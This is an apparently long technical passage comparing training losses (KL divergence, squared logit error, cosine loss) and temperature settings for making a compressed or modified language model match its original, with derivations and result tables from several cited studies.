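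A small KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee. Suppose the original's logits are $(4, 2, -20, -30)$ and the modified model swaps the last two. Both tokens are so improbable that the KL divergence is only about $3 \times 10^{-10}$ nats, but the squared logit error is 200. A model could make changes like this for thousands of tokens at every position, rearranging its output embeddings with almost no effect on the KL divergence. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers constructed pairs of models whose KL divergence is arbitrarily small but whose embeddings no linear map can bring close together.

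To get a guarantee from KL divergence, Nielsen and colleagues have to assume that both models give every token a probability of at least some $\tau$ below one third. Then

$$2\,d_{\text{KL}} \;\le\; d_{\text{logit}}^2 \;\le\; \frac{4\,(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\; d_{\text{KL}},$$

where $d_{\text{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence. The left-hand inequality holds without the assumption, so a small logit distance always means a small KL divergence. The right-hand one is very weak for a language model. Suppose the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens and the smallest probability is one in ten billion. At a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, the inequality allows a squared logit distance of about 200 billion. The limit on the probabilities already keeps it below 140 million, so the KL divergence adds no information until it falls below about 0.000006 nats.

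### Experiments on image classifiers

Nielsen and colleagues tested the theory by training students with each loss. They used a synthetic dataset with 7 classes, the CIFAR-100 photographs, and a set of generated bird pictures in 33 classes. Each bird picture also has one of 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. They trained the teachers for the bird dataset on the classes and the attributes, so that a linear classifier could predict the attribute from the teacher's embedding 92 per cent of the time. The results below are averages over 25 students, five for each of five teachers.

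| Data | Student's loss | Class accuracy (%) | Mean canonical correlation with teacher | Attribute accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL divergence | 99.9 | 0.58 | – |
| Synthetic | Squared logit error | 99.9 | 0.999 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 48.0 | 0.52 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit error | 49.3 | 0.76 | – |
| Birds | KL divergence | 93 | 0.42 | 6 |
| Birds | Squared logit error | 92 | 0.99 | 72 |

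The bird students identified the classes about equally well, but those trained on KL divergence retained almost no information about the attributes (guessing would score 3 per cent). On the synthetic and bird data, the students trained on squared error also reached a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it. Squared error's advantage on these datasets may therefore come partly from easier training, in addition to the effect that the theory describes.

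These results matter to developers who read information from a model's output embeddings, for instance with a linear probe that estimates whether a statement is true. They may matter less for a lightly modified model, because it starts with the original's embeddings and KL training puts little pressure on it to rearrange them, whereas the students in these experiments each started from a different random seed. Embeddings may also stay similar without a guarantee. Nielsen and colleagues note that other studies have found linearly similar embeddings in models trained with cross-entropy, which is closely related to KL divergence.

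The theorems are narrower than their names might suggest, because they cover only the output embedding. Two models could still compute it differently in earlier layers. The guarantees are also averages over a particular distribution of inputs, so they don't extend to other text. The bounds may also be loose in a language model with thousands of dimensions, where $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ could be tiny, and no language-model experiments check this.

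The theorems also guarantee only a linear map between the embeddings, not equality, so a probe built for the original might fail on the modified model. Freezing the unembedding matrix $W_U$ solves that problem. The squared logit error is then $\|W_U(e' - e)\|^2$, where $e$ and $e'$ are the two output embeddings. If the columns of $W_U$ are linearly independent, as they normally are, this error is zero only when the embeddings are equal. It is then a squared distance between output embeddings that gives more weight to the directions $W_U$ amplifies.

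### Comparisons on language models

Squared error has done worse than KL divergence in language models, at least on task scores and next-token prediction. Muralidharan and colleagues compared four losses on an 8-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family, adding each to the ordinary next-token loss:

| Loss added to the next-token loss | Next-token loss on held-out text | Perplexity on WikiText |
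|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 2.117 | 8.791 |
| Cosine | 2.134 | 8.965 |
| Reverse KL divergence | 2.140 | 9.008 |
| Squared error | 2.144 | 9.007 |

KL divergence without the next-token loss did better still, at 2.107. KL divergence and squared error differ by only about 2.7 per cent in perplexity on the held-out text. The comparison measures how well the models predict text, not how closely they follow the original model.

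The size of the vocabulary is a likely reason for the gap. These models have 256,000 tokens, and squared error on logits weights them all equally, so most of the training signal would come from tokens with almost no chance of appearing. This explanation is uncertain because Muralidharan and colleagues define their loss on the probabilities after the softmax. If their squared error also compares probabilities, it already gives improbable tokens little weight, and something else must explain why it did worse. One possibility is that its gradient nearly vanishes when the modified model gives almost no probability to a token that has a high probability under the original.

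A newer comparison from NVIDIA avoids this ambiguity and is closer to the case of a light modification. In *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026) stored the weights and internal values of finished models in a 4-bit format, then trained each model to match its original. They compared KL divergence with squared error on the logits for two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, using mathematics, science and programming tests. KL divergence scored higher in five of the seven comparisons and tied in the other two. The largest gap was 2.4 points, on graduate-level science questions (62.7 against 60.3). In a separate test, a 49-billion-parameter model trained with KL divergence ended only 0.004 nats from its original. Xin and colleagues don't give that figure for squared error, so their results don't show which loss produces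 the closer match.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of the weights directly. They trained a GPT-2 model with about 0.1 billion parameters to imitate a GPT-2 teacher with 1.5 billion, and scored both models' answers to five sets of instructions by their overlap with reference answers. The teacher scored 23.0.

| Student's loss | Average score |
|---|---|
| Squared error, all tokens equal | 8.63 |
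| Centred squared error, all tokens equal | 13.37 |
| KL divergence | 16.68 |
| Squared error, weighted by the student's probabilities | 20.39 |
| Centred squared error, weighted by the student's probabilities | 20.65 |

Ignoring constant shifts helped, but changing the weights helped far more. With the right weights, squared error even beat KL divergence. This is good evidence that equal weighting makes plain squared error do badly with a large vocabulary.

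When Kim and colleagues weighted the squared error by the teacher's probabilities instead, however, the score fell to 0.09. The student could probably then give high logits to tokens that had almost no probability under the teacher, because those errors had almost no weight. KL divergence also weights errors by the teacher's probabilities when the models are close, but it doesn't have this problem. Its gradient is $q_i - p_i$, which stays large for any token to which the student gives far too much probability. Weighting by the student's own probabilities can also work badly. A different student trained that way on only about 1,000 examples of school arithmetic solved none of the test problems, while one trained with KL divergence solved 24 per cent.

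The last loss in the table is less new than it appears. *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) derives the gradient of the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. Writing out the logarithms in terms of logits gives

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{\partial z'_i} = q_i \left(\log\frac{q_i}{p_i} - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right) = q_i \Bigl(\delta_i - \sum_v q_v\,\delta_v\Bigr).$$

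The gradient of reverse KL is the same, up to a constant factor, as that of the centred squared error weighted by the student's probabilities. In the same experiments, however, reverse KL scored 18.88 and the weighted squared error 20.65. Since the two losses push the logits in the same direction, the gap of almost two points must come from something else, such as the tuning of the training runs. Similar gaps between other losses in the comparison may not mean much either. The drop to 8.63 for plain squared error is much too large to dismiss this way.

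The GPT-2 student is also far too small to copy its teacher, so the weights determine which errors it keeps. A lightly modified model may be able to match the original almost everywhere, in which case all of these losses are close to zero at the same solution. The weights then mostly affect how fast training reaches that solution and which small errors remain.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

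Forward KL mainly penalises low probability on tokens that are likely under the original. Reverse KL, as *TempQuant* (2026) notes for compressed language models, is large when the modified model puts probability where the original does not. As the modified model's probability for a token approaches zero, the forward KL gradient for that token's logit approaches $-p_i$, so training keeps raising the logit, but the reverse KL gradient approaches zero. Reverse KL can therefore fail to restore a likely token that the modification has almost eliminated.

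Muralidharan and colleagues found that forward KL worked much better than reverse KL on a model that had lost half its layers. Training with forward KL alone gave a next-token loss of 2.155, compared with 2.665 for reverse KL. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports better results with reverse KL. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learning from a 32-billion-parameter one averaged 27.3 on five sets of instructions with reverse KL and 25.7 with forward KL.

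The two results can both be right because they measure different things. Next-token loss heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to a word that does occur, a mistake that forward KL also discourages. A test of written answers rewards a model for concentrating on a few good ones, even if it neglects others that the original might have given. A faithful copy has to preserve those other answers too, so forward KL suits it better. Some researchers mix the two. In *KDFP*, Swift and Psounis (2026) continued pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter model with a 2.8-billion-parameter teacher, and got their best results by comparing the models with a blend of 75 per cent teacher and 25 per cent student probabilities. They too judged the result by benchmark scores.

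The direction of the KL divergence should matter less for a lightly modified model, because both directions reduce to nearly the same weighted squared error when the models are close. In the tea example, the two values were almost equal. The direction matters more just after a damaging modification, when the modified model may give almost no probability to some tokens that are likely under the original.

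At the other extreme, when the models are almost identical, rounding errors can distort the KL divergence. The divergence is never negative in theory, but *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that the KL function in PyTorch, a widely used software library, can return negative values. The errors affect divergences below about a thousandth of a nat, so a developer who needs a match that close should compute the divergence in higher precision.

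## What temperature does, and when direct logit matching does better

At its ordinary setting, KL divergence depends mostly on the few tokens that are likely under the original, while squared logit error counts every token equally. A temperature moves the loss from the first towards the second. Hinton and colleagues introduced it into distillation in 2015. They divide every logit by a number $\tau$ before the softmax, which gives the original model the softened probabilities

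$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}.$$

The modified model's $q_i(\tau)$ come from its own logits $z'$ in the same way. Logits of $(4, 2, 0)$ give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 at temperature 1. At temperature 4 they flatten to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, and at temperature 0.5 they sharpen to 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003. The loss is the KL divergence between the softened distributions, multiplied by the squared temperature:

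$$L_\tau = \tau^2 \sum_i p_i(\tau)\,\log\frac{p_i(\tau)}{q_i(\tau)}.$$

Both models use the same temperature, and only when computing the loss. This temperature is separate from the one a user sets when sampling text. *TempQuant*, for example, adjusts a compressed model's sampling temperature to bring its output closer to the original's, without changing the weights.

At any positive temperature, the loss is zero exactly when the two models' logits differ only by a constant, which is also when their ordinary probabilities are equal. Temperature, like the choice between losses, therefore matters less when the modified model can get very close to the original.

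### The gradient and its two limits

The slope of the KL divergence with respect to a scaled logit $z'_i/\tau$ is $q_i(\tau) - p_i(\tau)$, by the same calculation as at temperature one. Going from the scaled logit to $z'_i$ brings in a factor of $1/\tau$, and the $\tau^2$ in front of the loss turns this into $\tau$:

$$\frac{\partial L_\tau}{\partial z'_i} = \tau\,\bigl(q_i(\tau) - p_i(\tau)\bigr).$$

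Multiplying the loss by $\tau^2$ keeps its gradient at a steady scale as the temperature changes. At high temperatures, the two softened distributions differ by an amount proportional to $1/\tau$, so without the factor the gradient would shrink as $1/\tau^2$ and any other loss in the training objective would dominate.

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, worked out what happens at both extremes. (They are a different group from the Kim, Shin and colleagues who compared weighted losses on GPT-2.) When $\tau$ is much larger than the logits, $\exp(z_i/\tau)$ is close to $1 + z_i/\tau$. With $K$ classes or tokens and a mean logit of $\bar z$, this gives

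$$p_i(\tau) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_i - \bar z}{\tau}\right).$$

Subtracting this from the same expression for $q_i(\tau)$ and multiplying by $\tau$ gives the gradient in the limit. As before, $\delta_i = z'_i - z_i$ is the error in each logit and $\bar\delta$ is the average error:

$$\lim_{\tau\to\infty} \frac{\partial L_\tau}{\partial z'_i} = \frac{1}{K}\,(\delta_i - \bar\delta), \qquad \lim_{\tau\to\infty} L_\tau = \frac{1}{2K}\,\|z' - z\|^2 - \frac{1}{2}\,\bar\delta^2.$$

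The first term of the limiting loss is the squared logit error, up to a constant factor. The second depends only on the difference between the two models' mean logits. Hinton and colleagues assumed both means are zero, which removes the second term. Luong and Chen (2026) prove in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* that reverse KL divergence has the same limit under this assumption.

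As the temperature falls towards zero, each softened distribution puts all its probability on its top token. The gradient divided by $\tau$ then approaches

$$\mathbf{1}\bigl[i = \arg\max z'\bigr] - \mathbf{1}\bigl[i = \arg\max z\bigr],$$

which is zero for every token if the two models agree on the top one. Kim and colleagues call this label matching, and the other extreme logit matching. The $\tau^2$ factor makes the gradient itself vanish at low temperatures, even where the models disagree, so they recommend replacing it with $\tau$ whenever $\tau$ is below one.

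The table shows two of the earlier modifications of the logits $(4, 2, 0)$: copy A, with $(2, 1, 0)$, and copy B, with $(4, 2, -3)$. The last row shows the squared logit error divided by $2K = 6$ to put it on the same scale.

| Loss | Gradient for copy A | Loss for copy A | Loss for copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, temperature 0.5 | (−0.057, 0.050, 0.008) | 0.022 | 0.0004 |
| KL, temperature 1 | (−0.202, 0.127, 0.074) | 0.116 | 0.032 |
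| KL, temperature 2 | (−0.318, 0.125, 0.193) | 0.241 | 0.250 |
| KL, temperature 4 | (−0.349, 0.077, 0.272) | 0.306 | 0.580 |
| KL, high-temperature limit | (−0.333, 0, 0.333) | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| Squared logit error ÷ 6 | (−0.667, −0.333, 0) | 0.833 | 1.500 |

As before, KL divergence at temperature 1 lowers copy A's second logit, while squared error raises it. In the high-temperature limit, KL divergence leaves that logit unchanged because its error of −1 equals the average error.

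Temperature also changes which copy counts as closer to the original. At temperature 1, copy A is more than three times as far from the original as copy B. The distances are nearly equal at temperature 2, and in the high-temperature limit copy B is three times as far away as copy A. Yet a user who samples at temperature 1 would notice the change in copy A much sooner.

When the errors are small, the whole effect of temperature is a change in how much each token counts. The approximation for KL divergence at temperature one carries over with softened weights:

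$$L_\tau \approx \frac{1}{2} \sum_i p_i(\tau)\,\bigl(\delta_i - \bar\delta_{p(\tau)}\bigr)^2, \qquad \bar\delta_{p(\tau)} = \sum_i p_i(\tau)\,\delta_i.$$

The ratio between two tokens' weights at temperature $\tau$ is the ratio of their probabilities at temperature 1, raised to the power $1/\tau$. A token with a probability of 0.5 has 500,000 times the weight of a one-in-a-million token at temperature 1, but only about 700 times the weight at temperature 2 and 27 times at temperature 4.

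### The leftover mean term

The term $-\tfrac12\bar\delta^2$ is the difference between plain and centred squared error. Moving the modified model's mean logit away from the original's leaves the full loss unchanged, because this term lowers the loss by exactly as much as the squared error raises it. Kim and colleagues see the term as an obstacle to matching the logits, since on its own it would reward that move. The gradient's components add up to zero at every temperature, so nothing pulls the mean logit back if other updates move it. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, the teacher's logits summed to nearly zero for each picture, while the students' sums strayed further from zero as the temperature rose.

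They also connect the term to the size of the network's internal vectors. Let $e$ be the vector that enters the last layer and $\bar w$ the average row of that layer's matrix, so that the mean logit is $\bar w \cdot e$. If the teacher's mean logit is zero, the leftover term satisfies

$$-\tfrac12\,(\bar w \cdot e)^2 \;\ge\; -\tfrac12\,\|\bar w\|^2\,\|e\|^2.$$

This term can go lower when the vector is longer, so Kim and colleagues argue that training at high temperature stretches the vectors. In their plots, the vectors are more widely spread for the student trained in the high-temperature limit than for the one trained on squared error. But the inequality shows only that stretching is possible, not why training would cause it, because a shift doesn't lower the full loss.

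Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change a model's predictions, so removing such a shift can only help indirectly, through the course of training or through the internal vectors. Kim and colleagues have some evidence of an indirect effect. They measured expected calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on the training images. It was 8.4 per cent for the teacher, 10.5 for the student trained on squared error and 14.4 for the student trained in the high-temperature limit. A shift can't change a model's confidence, so the two students must differ in some other way too.

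Most of this probably doesn't apply to a lightly modified language model. Training can't stretch the output embedding if the final normalisation fixes its length, and a frozen unembedding matrix allows little uniform shift in the logits.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Kim and colleagues trained students on CIFAR-100 without using the correct labels. The networks are Wide ResNets, image classifiers whose names give their depth and then their width. The teacher, a WRN-28-4, had a test accuracy of 78.88 per cent. The table gives test accuracy for three of the five student sizes they tried.

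| Student's loss | WRN-16-2 (smaller) | WRN-28-4 (same as teacher) | WRN-40-6 (larger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, temperature 1 | 72.90 | 78.01 | 79.69 |
| KL, temperature 3 | 74.24 | 78.84 | 79.94 |
| KL, temperature 5 | 74.88 | 79.36 | 79.87 |
| KL, temperature 20 | 75.15 | 79.72 | 79.82 |
| KL, high-temperature limit | 75.51 | 79.61 | 79.80 |
| Squared logit error | 75.54 | 79.79 | 80.25 |

Squared error equalled or beat the best KL setting for all five students, but never by more than 0.31 points, and the results have no error bars. For the smallest student, raising the temperature produced nearly all of the 2.6-point gain, and removing the leftover mean term added only 0.03 points. So the gain came mainly from weighting the classes more evenly.

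That weighting seems to have helped by keeping the student from fitting its training pictures too closely. At temperature 1, the smallest student classified 99.3 per cent of its training pictures correctly. At temperature 5 and above, it classified only about 93 per cent correctly but was more accurate on new pictures. This is a benefit to generalisation, and it is little evidence of fidelity. The student with the same architecture as the teacher was almost a percentage point more accurate than the teacher, which was only possible because it gave different answers.

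Kim and colleagues also measured the distance between each student's logits and the teacher's. It fell as the temperature rose and was smallest with squared error. This is closer to a test of fidelity, but they used the training images. The distance also includes the uniform shift that KL divergence ignores, which accounts for part of squared error's lead.

### Where squared error does worse

The ranking reversed on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. With a ResNet-152 teacher and a ResNet-50 student, KL divergence at temperature 20 gave 77.52 per cent accuracy. Squared error gave 75.84 per cent, below the 76.28 per cent that the student reached without a teacher.

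Kim and colleagues suggest that the teacher's errors caused the gap. The teacher classified only 81 per cent of its own training pictures correctly, and a student that copies its logits in full also copies its mistakes. That may be part of the explanation, but temperature 20 is already close to full logit matching. If a picture's logits span 20 points, the largest and smallest weights at that temperature differ by a factor of only 2.7, so equal weighting can hardly account for the 1.7-point gap. The scale of the loss is another possible cause. As Kim and colleagues write it, squared error is $2K$ times as large as the matching part of the KL loss, or 2,000 times for 1,000 classes. Unless they compensated for this, the two students trained at very different effective learning rates.

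A second experiment better supports their explanation. They stopped training a teacher after 10 passes through CIFAR-100, when it classified only 53.8 per cent of its training pictures correctly, and trained WRN-16-2 students from it. The best student used a temperature of 0.5 and reached 52.07 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell steadily at higher temperatures, from 51.36 per cent at temperature 1 to 49.69 at temperature 20, and was 49.20 with squared error. A low temperature passes on little besides the teacher's top choice, which was evidently more reliable than the rest of its output.

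They found a similar pattern when they gave a random share of the training pictures wrong labels before training the teacher. Matching the teacher's logits gave a better student than training the same network directly on the corrupted labels when less than half of the labels were wrong, but not when more than half were. KL divergence at a temperature of 1 or below did best, and 0.5 worked especially well.

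These results favor logit matching when the goal is a faithful copy. The low-temperature students did better because they ignored part of what their teachers had learned, but a faithful copy should reproduce even the original's mistakes. An unreliable original is a reason to avoid logit matching only if the modified model is supposed to be right more often than the original.

### Temperature with a large vocabulary

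A temperature that is mild for an image classifier can be drastic for a language model. Suppose one option has a logit 20 points above all the others, which are equal. With 100 classes, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 lowers its probability from almost 1 to 0.89. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the same change lowers it from 0.9995 to 0.003, and almost all the probability moves to tokens that the original would almost never choose. Real logits vary much more, but the number of unlikely tokens has the same effect.

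Muralidharan and colleagues, whose models have a vocabulary of that size, tried temperatures of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 3 when they retrained pruned models, and 1 worked best. They don't give scores for the individual settings. They reasoned that image classifiers produce sharply peaked outputs, which benefit from softening, whereas a language model's outputs are already more spread out, so a temperature below one might remove noise. In a related test, they kept only the teacher's top $K$ tokens. Keeping 100 or fewer clearly reduced accuracy, but larger values did no better or worse than the full vocabulary. In their setting, then, the unlikely tokens that a high temperature emphasises seem to have contributed very little. (The early trials for *Distilling Sequential Computation in Transformer Language Models* failed even with 1,024 tokens, so this may not hold everywhere.)

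Luong and Chen make the best case for higher temperatures in language models. They point out that most recent methods leave the temperature at 1, and comparisons between forward and reverse KL usually assume the same. They trained students on about 14,000 instructions with answers written by the teacher, tried six temperatures from 1.5 to 4 for each loss, and scored the students' answers by their overlap with reference answers. The table compares temperature 1 with the best of the six. The averages cover three sets of instructions for the first two pairs and five for the others, so only the changes are comparable between rows.

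| Teacher → student | Forward KL, τ = 1 | Forward KL, best τ | Reverse KL, τ = 1 | Reverse KL, best τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5B → 0.1B | 19.70 | 25.53 | 23.21 | 23.70 |
| OPT, 6.7B → 1.3B | 25.00 | 29.08 | 25.17 | 28.63 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B → 1B | 22.90 | 26.06 | 27.21 | 26.02 |
| Qwen3, 4B → 1.7B | 25.57 | 26.65 | 28.99 | 27.49 |

Forward KL improved in every pair, most often with the temperature between 2.5 and 3.5 in the older models. Luong and Chen conclude that earlier work underrated forward KL by testing it only at temperature 1. In the two newer families, however, reverse KL at temperature 1 scored higher than forward KL at any temperature, and raising the temperature made reverse KL worse.

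They explain that temperature changes the target itself in forward KL, since the teacher's softened probabilities also serve as the weights. In reverse KL, the student's softened probabilities weight the gaps between the two models' logits, so temperature changes each gap's weight but not the gap itself.

Raising the temperature also helps only up to a point. Averaged over all five sets of instructions, Luong and Chen's GPT-2 student scored 16.7 at temperature 1 and 21.1 at the best higher temperature. *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* used GPT-2 models of the same sizes and reported almost identical scores for the teacher and for KL divergence at temperature 1. In that study, centred squared error, which is the high-temperature limit of KL divergence, scored only 13.4. The best temperature for Luong and Chen's student was therefore above 1 but finite.

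A temperature of about 3 helped Luong and Chen's students but not the pruned models at NVIDIA, and a likely reason is the amount of training data. Luong and Chen went through their 14,000 examples 20 times, so their students could easily overfit, and softer targets may have reduced overfitting as they did on CIFAR-100. At NVIDIA, Muralidharan and colleagues trained on 1.8 billion tokens of general text, so they had much less to gain from this effect. They also judged their models by next-token prediction, which depends directly on the probabilities at temperature 1.

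### A separate temperature for each token

One reply to a disappointing sweep is that no single temperature suits every token. In AdaKD, the method of Xie, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Oriented Token-Adaptive Knowledge Distillation*, tokens on which the two models disagree get a low temperature and tokens on which they nearly agree get a high one. It measures the disagreement at each position by the Hellinger distance, which lies between 0 and 1:

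$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_v \bigl(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{q_v}\bigr)^2}, \qquad \tau = \tau_0 \exp\!\Bigl(-c \tanh\bigl(\log (s/\tilde s)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Here $\tilde s$ is the median distance in the current batch, $\tau_0$ is a base temperature and $c$ sets how strongly the temperature varies. AdaKD's main results use $\tau_0 = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, which keep the temperature between 0.61 and 1.65. A token with twice the median distance gets a temperature of 0.74, and one with half the median gets 1.35. The idea is that a student needs to match the teacher's top choice before it can learn the finer shape of the distribution. AdaKD also gradually drops the easiest tokens from the loss.

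Xie and colleagues tested these choices on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and reverse KL. They averaged the scores over three sets of instructions.

| Temperature rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1 for every token | 37.07 |
| 0.8 for every token | 37.17 |
| 1.2 for every token | 37.22 |
| 0.61 for every token | 38.15 |
| Varying by token, all tokens kept | 38.55 |
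| Full AdaKD | 39.01 |
| AdaKD reversed (high for hard tokens) | 35.67 |

The reversed rule did worse than no rule, which is good evidence that the direction matters. But setting the temperature to 0.61 for every token produced more than half of AdaKD's gain, so much of the benefit comes from lowering the temperature rather than adapting it to each token. The gain also depends on the loss. Over five sets of instructions, AdaKD added 1.27 points with reverse KL but only 0.07 with forward KL for the same pair of models.

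The theoretical argument for the rule is weaker than the results. Xie and colleagues derive that a low temperature gives hard tokens a larger gradient, in proportion to $1/\tau^2$. But their derivation omits the usual factor of $\tau^2$, which their definition of the loss includes, and restoring it exactly cancels the predicted effect. They also use the gradient of forward KL to explain a method they tested mainly with reverse KL. The improvement is real, but it must have another cause, perhaps the change in how much each token in the vocabulary counts.

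These scores, like Luong and Chen's, measure answer quality. Several of the Qwen2 students scored higher than their teacher, so the scores don't measure how faithfully a student copied its teacher.

### Choosing an objective for a light modification

No published study seems to have compared distillation at several temperatures against squared logit error on a lightly modified language model and measured fidelity. Xin and colleagues came closest, with 4-bit copies for which KL divergence scored at least as well as squared error on every test. They set the temperature to 1 for both models, "to precisely match the teacher's output distribution", and did not try other values. *OnlineQAT* (2026), which matches models with even fewer bits to their originals, uses reverse KL at a temperature of 0.6, the same temperature at which the compressed model generates its own training text. *A Functional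 Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) measures the divergence between the models' outputs, but for a tiny student trained on Shakespeare. At temperature 2, distillation lowered the divergence from 0.056 to 0.047.

If the aim is to preserve next-token probabilities, KL divergence at temperature 1 is the natural starting point because it directly measures how far those probabilities have shifted. Training at any other temperature reduces errors on some tokens but allows larger errors on others. If users will always sample at one temperature, such as 0.6, it makes sense to train at that temperature for the same reason. Training at a much lower temperature would be risky, because once the two models agree on the top token, training stops correcting the modified model's confidence.

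Squared logit error makes more sense when something other than the model's own predictions depends on the match, such as a probe that reads the output embeddings. A small logit distance guarantees that the embeddings stay closely related, while a small KL divergence does not. Squared error is also reasonable when the original model is well trained and there are only a few hundred outputs, as on CIFAR-100. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, it should probably supplement KL divergence rather than replace it.

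A temperature of 2 to 4 with forward KL is worth trying when the student is much smaller than its teacher, the training set is small and the quality of the answers matters more than how closely the student imitates the teacher. Few light modifications meet these conditions. An easy way to test the choice is to train one copy with each loss and compare the copies' KL divergence from the original at temperature 1, on text that neither was trained on. The final loss values are not comparable because the scale of the losses changes with temperature.

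## Combining the losses: ablations and running costs

Developers can add the losses described so far and train on the sum:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda\, L_{\cos} + \mu\, L_{\text{next}}.$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence at temperature 1, $L_{\cos}$ is the cosine loss at one or more layers, $L_{\text{next}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights. Setting $\mu$ to zero leaves only matching. With the cosine loss at the output embedding alone, one training step then looks like this:

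1. Run the original model on a batch of matching text without tracking gradients. Keep its output embedding $e_t$ and logits $z_t$ at every position $t$.
2. Run the modified model on the same batch to get $e'_t$ and $z'_t$.
3. Average $\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{softmax}(z_t)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z'_t))$ and $1 - \cos(e'_t, e_t)$ over all positions except padding.
4. Choose $\lambda$, hold it constant for this step, and compute $L$.
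5. Backpropagate $L$ through the modified model only, and update its weights.
6. Discard the original's outputs and take the next batch.

If the modification is itself a kind of training, its loss joins the sum in step 4.

### Weighting the terms

The terms differ in size. The cosine loss at one layer cannot exceed 2 and is often a few hundredths or less, while the KL divergence of a badly damaged model can be above 5. A squared distance between hidden states has no upper limit at all. Muralidharan and colleagues got better results when they recomputed the weight during training than when they kept it constant:

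$$\lambda = \frac{L_{\mathrm{KL}}}{L_{\text{hidden}}},$$

where $L_{\text{hidden}}$ is the loss on the hidden states. If the KL divergence is 0.1 and the cosine loss is 0.005, $\lambda$ is 20 and both terms contribute 0.1. The code has to treat this ratio as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise $\lambda L_{\text{hidden}}$ simplifies to $L_{\mathrm{KL}}$, and the hidden states drop out of training altogether.

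Software guides offer simpler rules. MaxText's *Distillation*, the guide for an open-source training library, suggests a weight of 0.1 to 2 for a cosine loss on internal activations and 0.01 to 0.1 for a squared distance. For a pruned model, it recommends lowering the cosine weight from 1 to 0.1 during training, so that a rigid internal match doesn't limit the model later. It also recommends raising the share of the next-token loss from 10 to 50 per cent, because the original's errors otherwise "start to bake in", but a faithful copy should keep those errors. The defaults in *Knowledge Distillation*, NVIDIA's guide for its Megatron Bridge software, suit a faithful copy better. They combine KL divergence at temperature 1 with a cosine loss on the output of the final normalisation, and they skip the next-token loss, which also saves memory.

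### Puzzle: every combination on one model

In *Puzzle*, Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) tested every combination of the three losses on one large model. They started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer chat model, and built a version with 51 billion parameters that generates text up to 2.17 times as fast. For each layer, they prepared substitutes for the attention and feed-forward steps that needed less compute or memory. Some had fewer attention heads or a narrower feed-forward step, some were a single matrix, and some skipped the step. With 54 options per layer, there were about $10^{138}$ possible models.

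They trained the substitutes separately on a billion tokens, each to reproduce the output of the part it would replace. They rated each substitute by putting it into the otherwise unchanged original and measuring the resulting KL divergence. An optimisation program then picked the set with the lowest total divergence within their speed and memory limits. In a smaller test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, they instead rated the substitutes by accuracy on half of the subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The resulting model did better on the other half than the one chosen by KL divergence (66.2 per cent against 64.9) but worse in conversation (7.57 out of 10 against 8.06).

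Each substitute had only received the original's hidden states as input, so errors built up once the substitutes ran one after another. To correct this, Bercovich and colleagues trained the assembled model end to end for about 5 billion tokens with each combination of losses. They added the losses without weights, and their cosine loss sums over all the layers. An average cosine of 0.99 would therefore add 0.8 to the total loss, several times the KL divergences in the table. MT-Bench is a conversation test in which a language model grades the answers out of ten. The average column is the mean of the MMLU score and ten times the MT-Bench score.

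| Losses used | MMLU | MT-Bench | Average | KL divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before end-to-end training) | 78.39 | 8.67 | 82.55 | 0.19 |
| Next-token | 78.55 | 7.71 | 77.83 | 0.31 |
| KL | 79.33 | 8.68 | 83.07 | 0.10 |
| Cosine | 79.40 | 8.74 | 83.40 | 0.16 |
| Cosine + KL | 79.61 | 8.87 | 84.16 | 0.11 |
| Next-token + KL | 79.26 | 8.85 | 83.88 | 0.14 |
| Next-token + cosine | 79.04 | 7.80 | 78.52 | 0.30 |
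| All three | 79.45 | 8.66 | 83.03 | 0.14 |
| Cosine + KL, 45 billion tokens | 80.20 | 8.99 | 85.10 | 0.08 |
| Original model | 81.66 | 8.93 | 85.48 | 0 |

Next-token training alone left the model worse than no training at all. Its conversation score fell by almost a full point, while its MMLU score rose slightly. Bercovich and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to the new text. They had the original's weights but not its training data, and their own mixture of code, Wikipedia, books, news and other web pages had a different distribution. This would explain the drop in conversation, because next-token loss trains the model to imitate its training text, and most web pages don't read like a chat assistant's answers.

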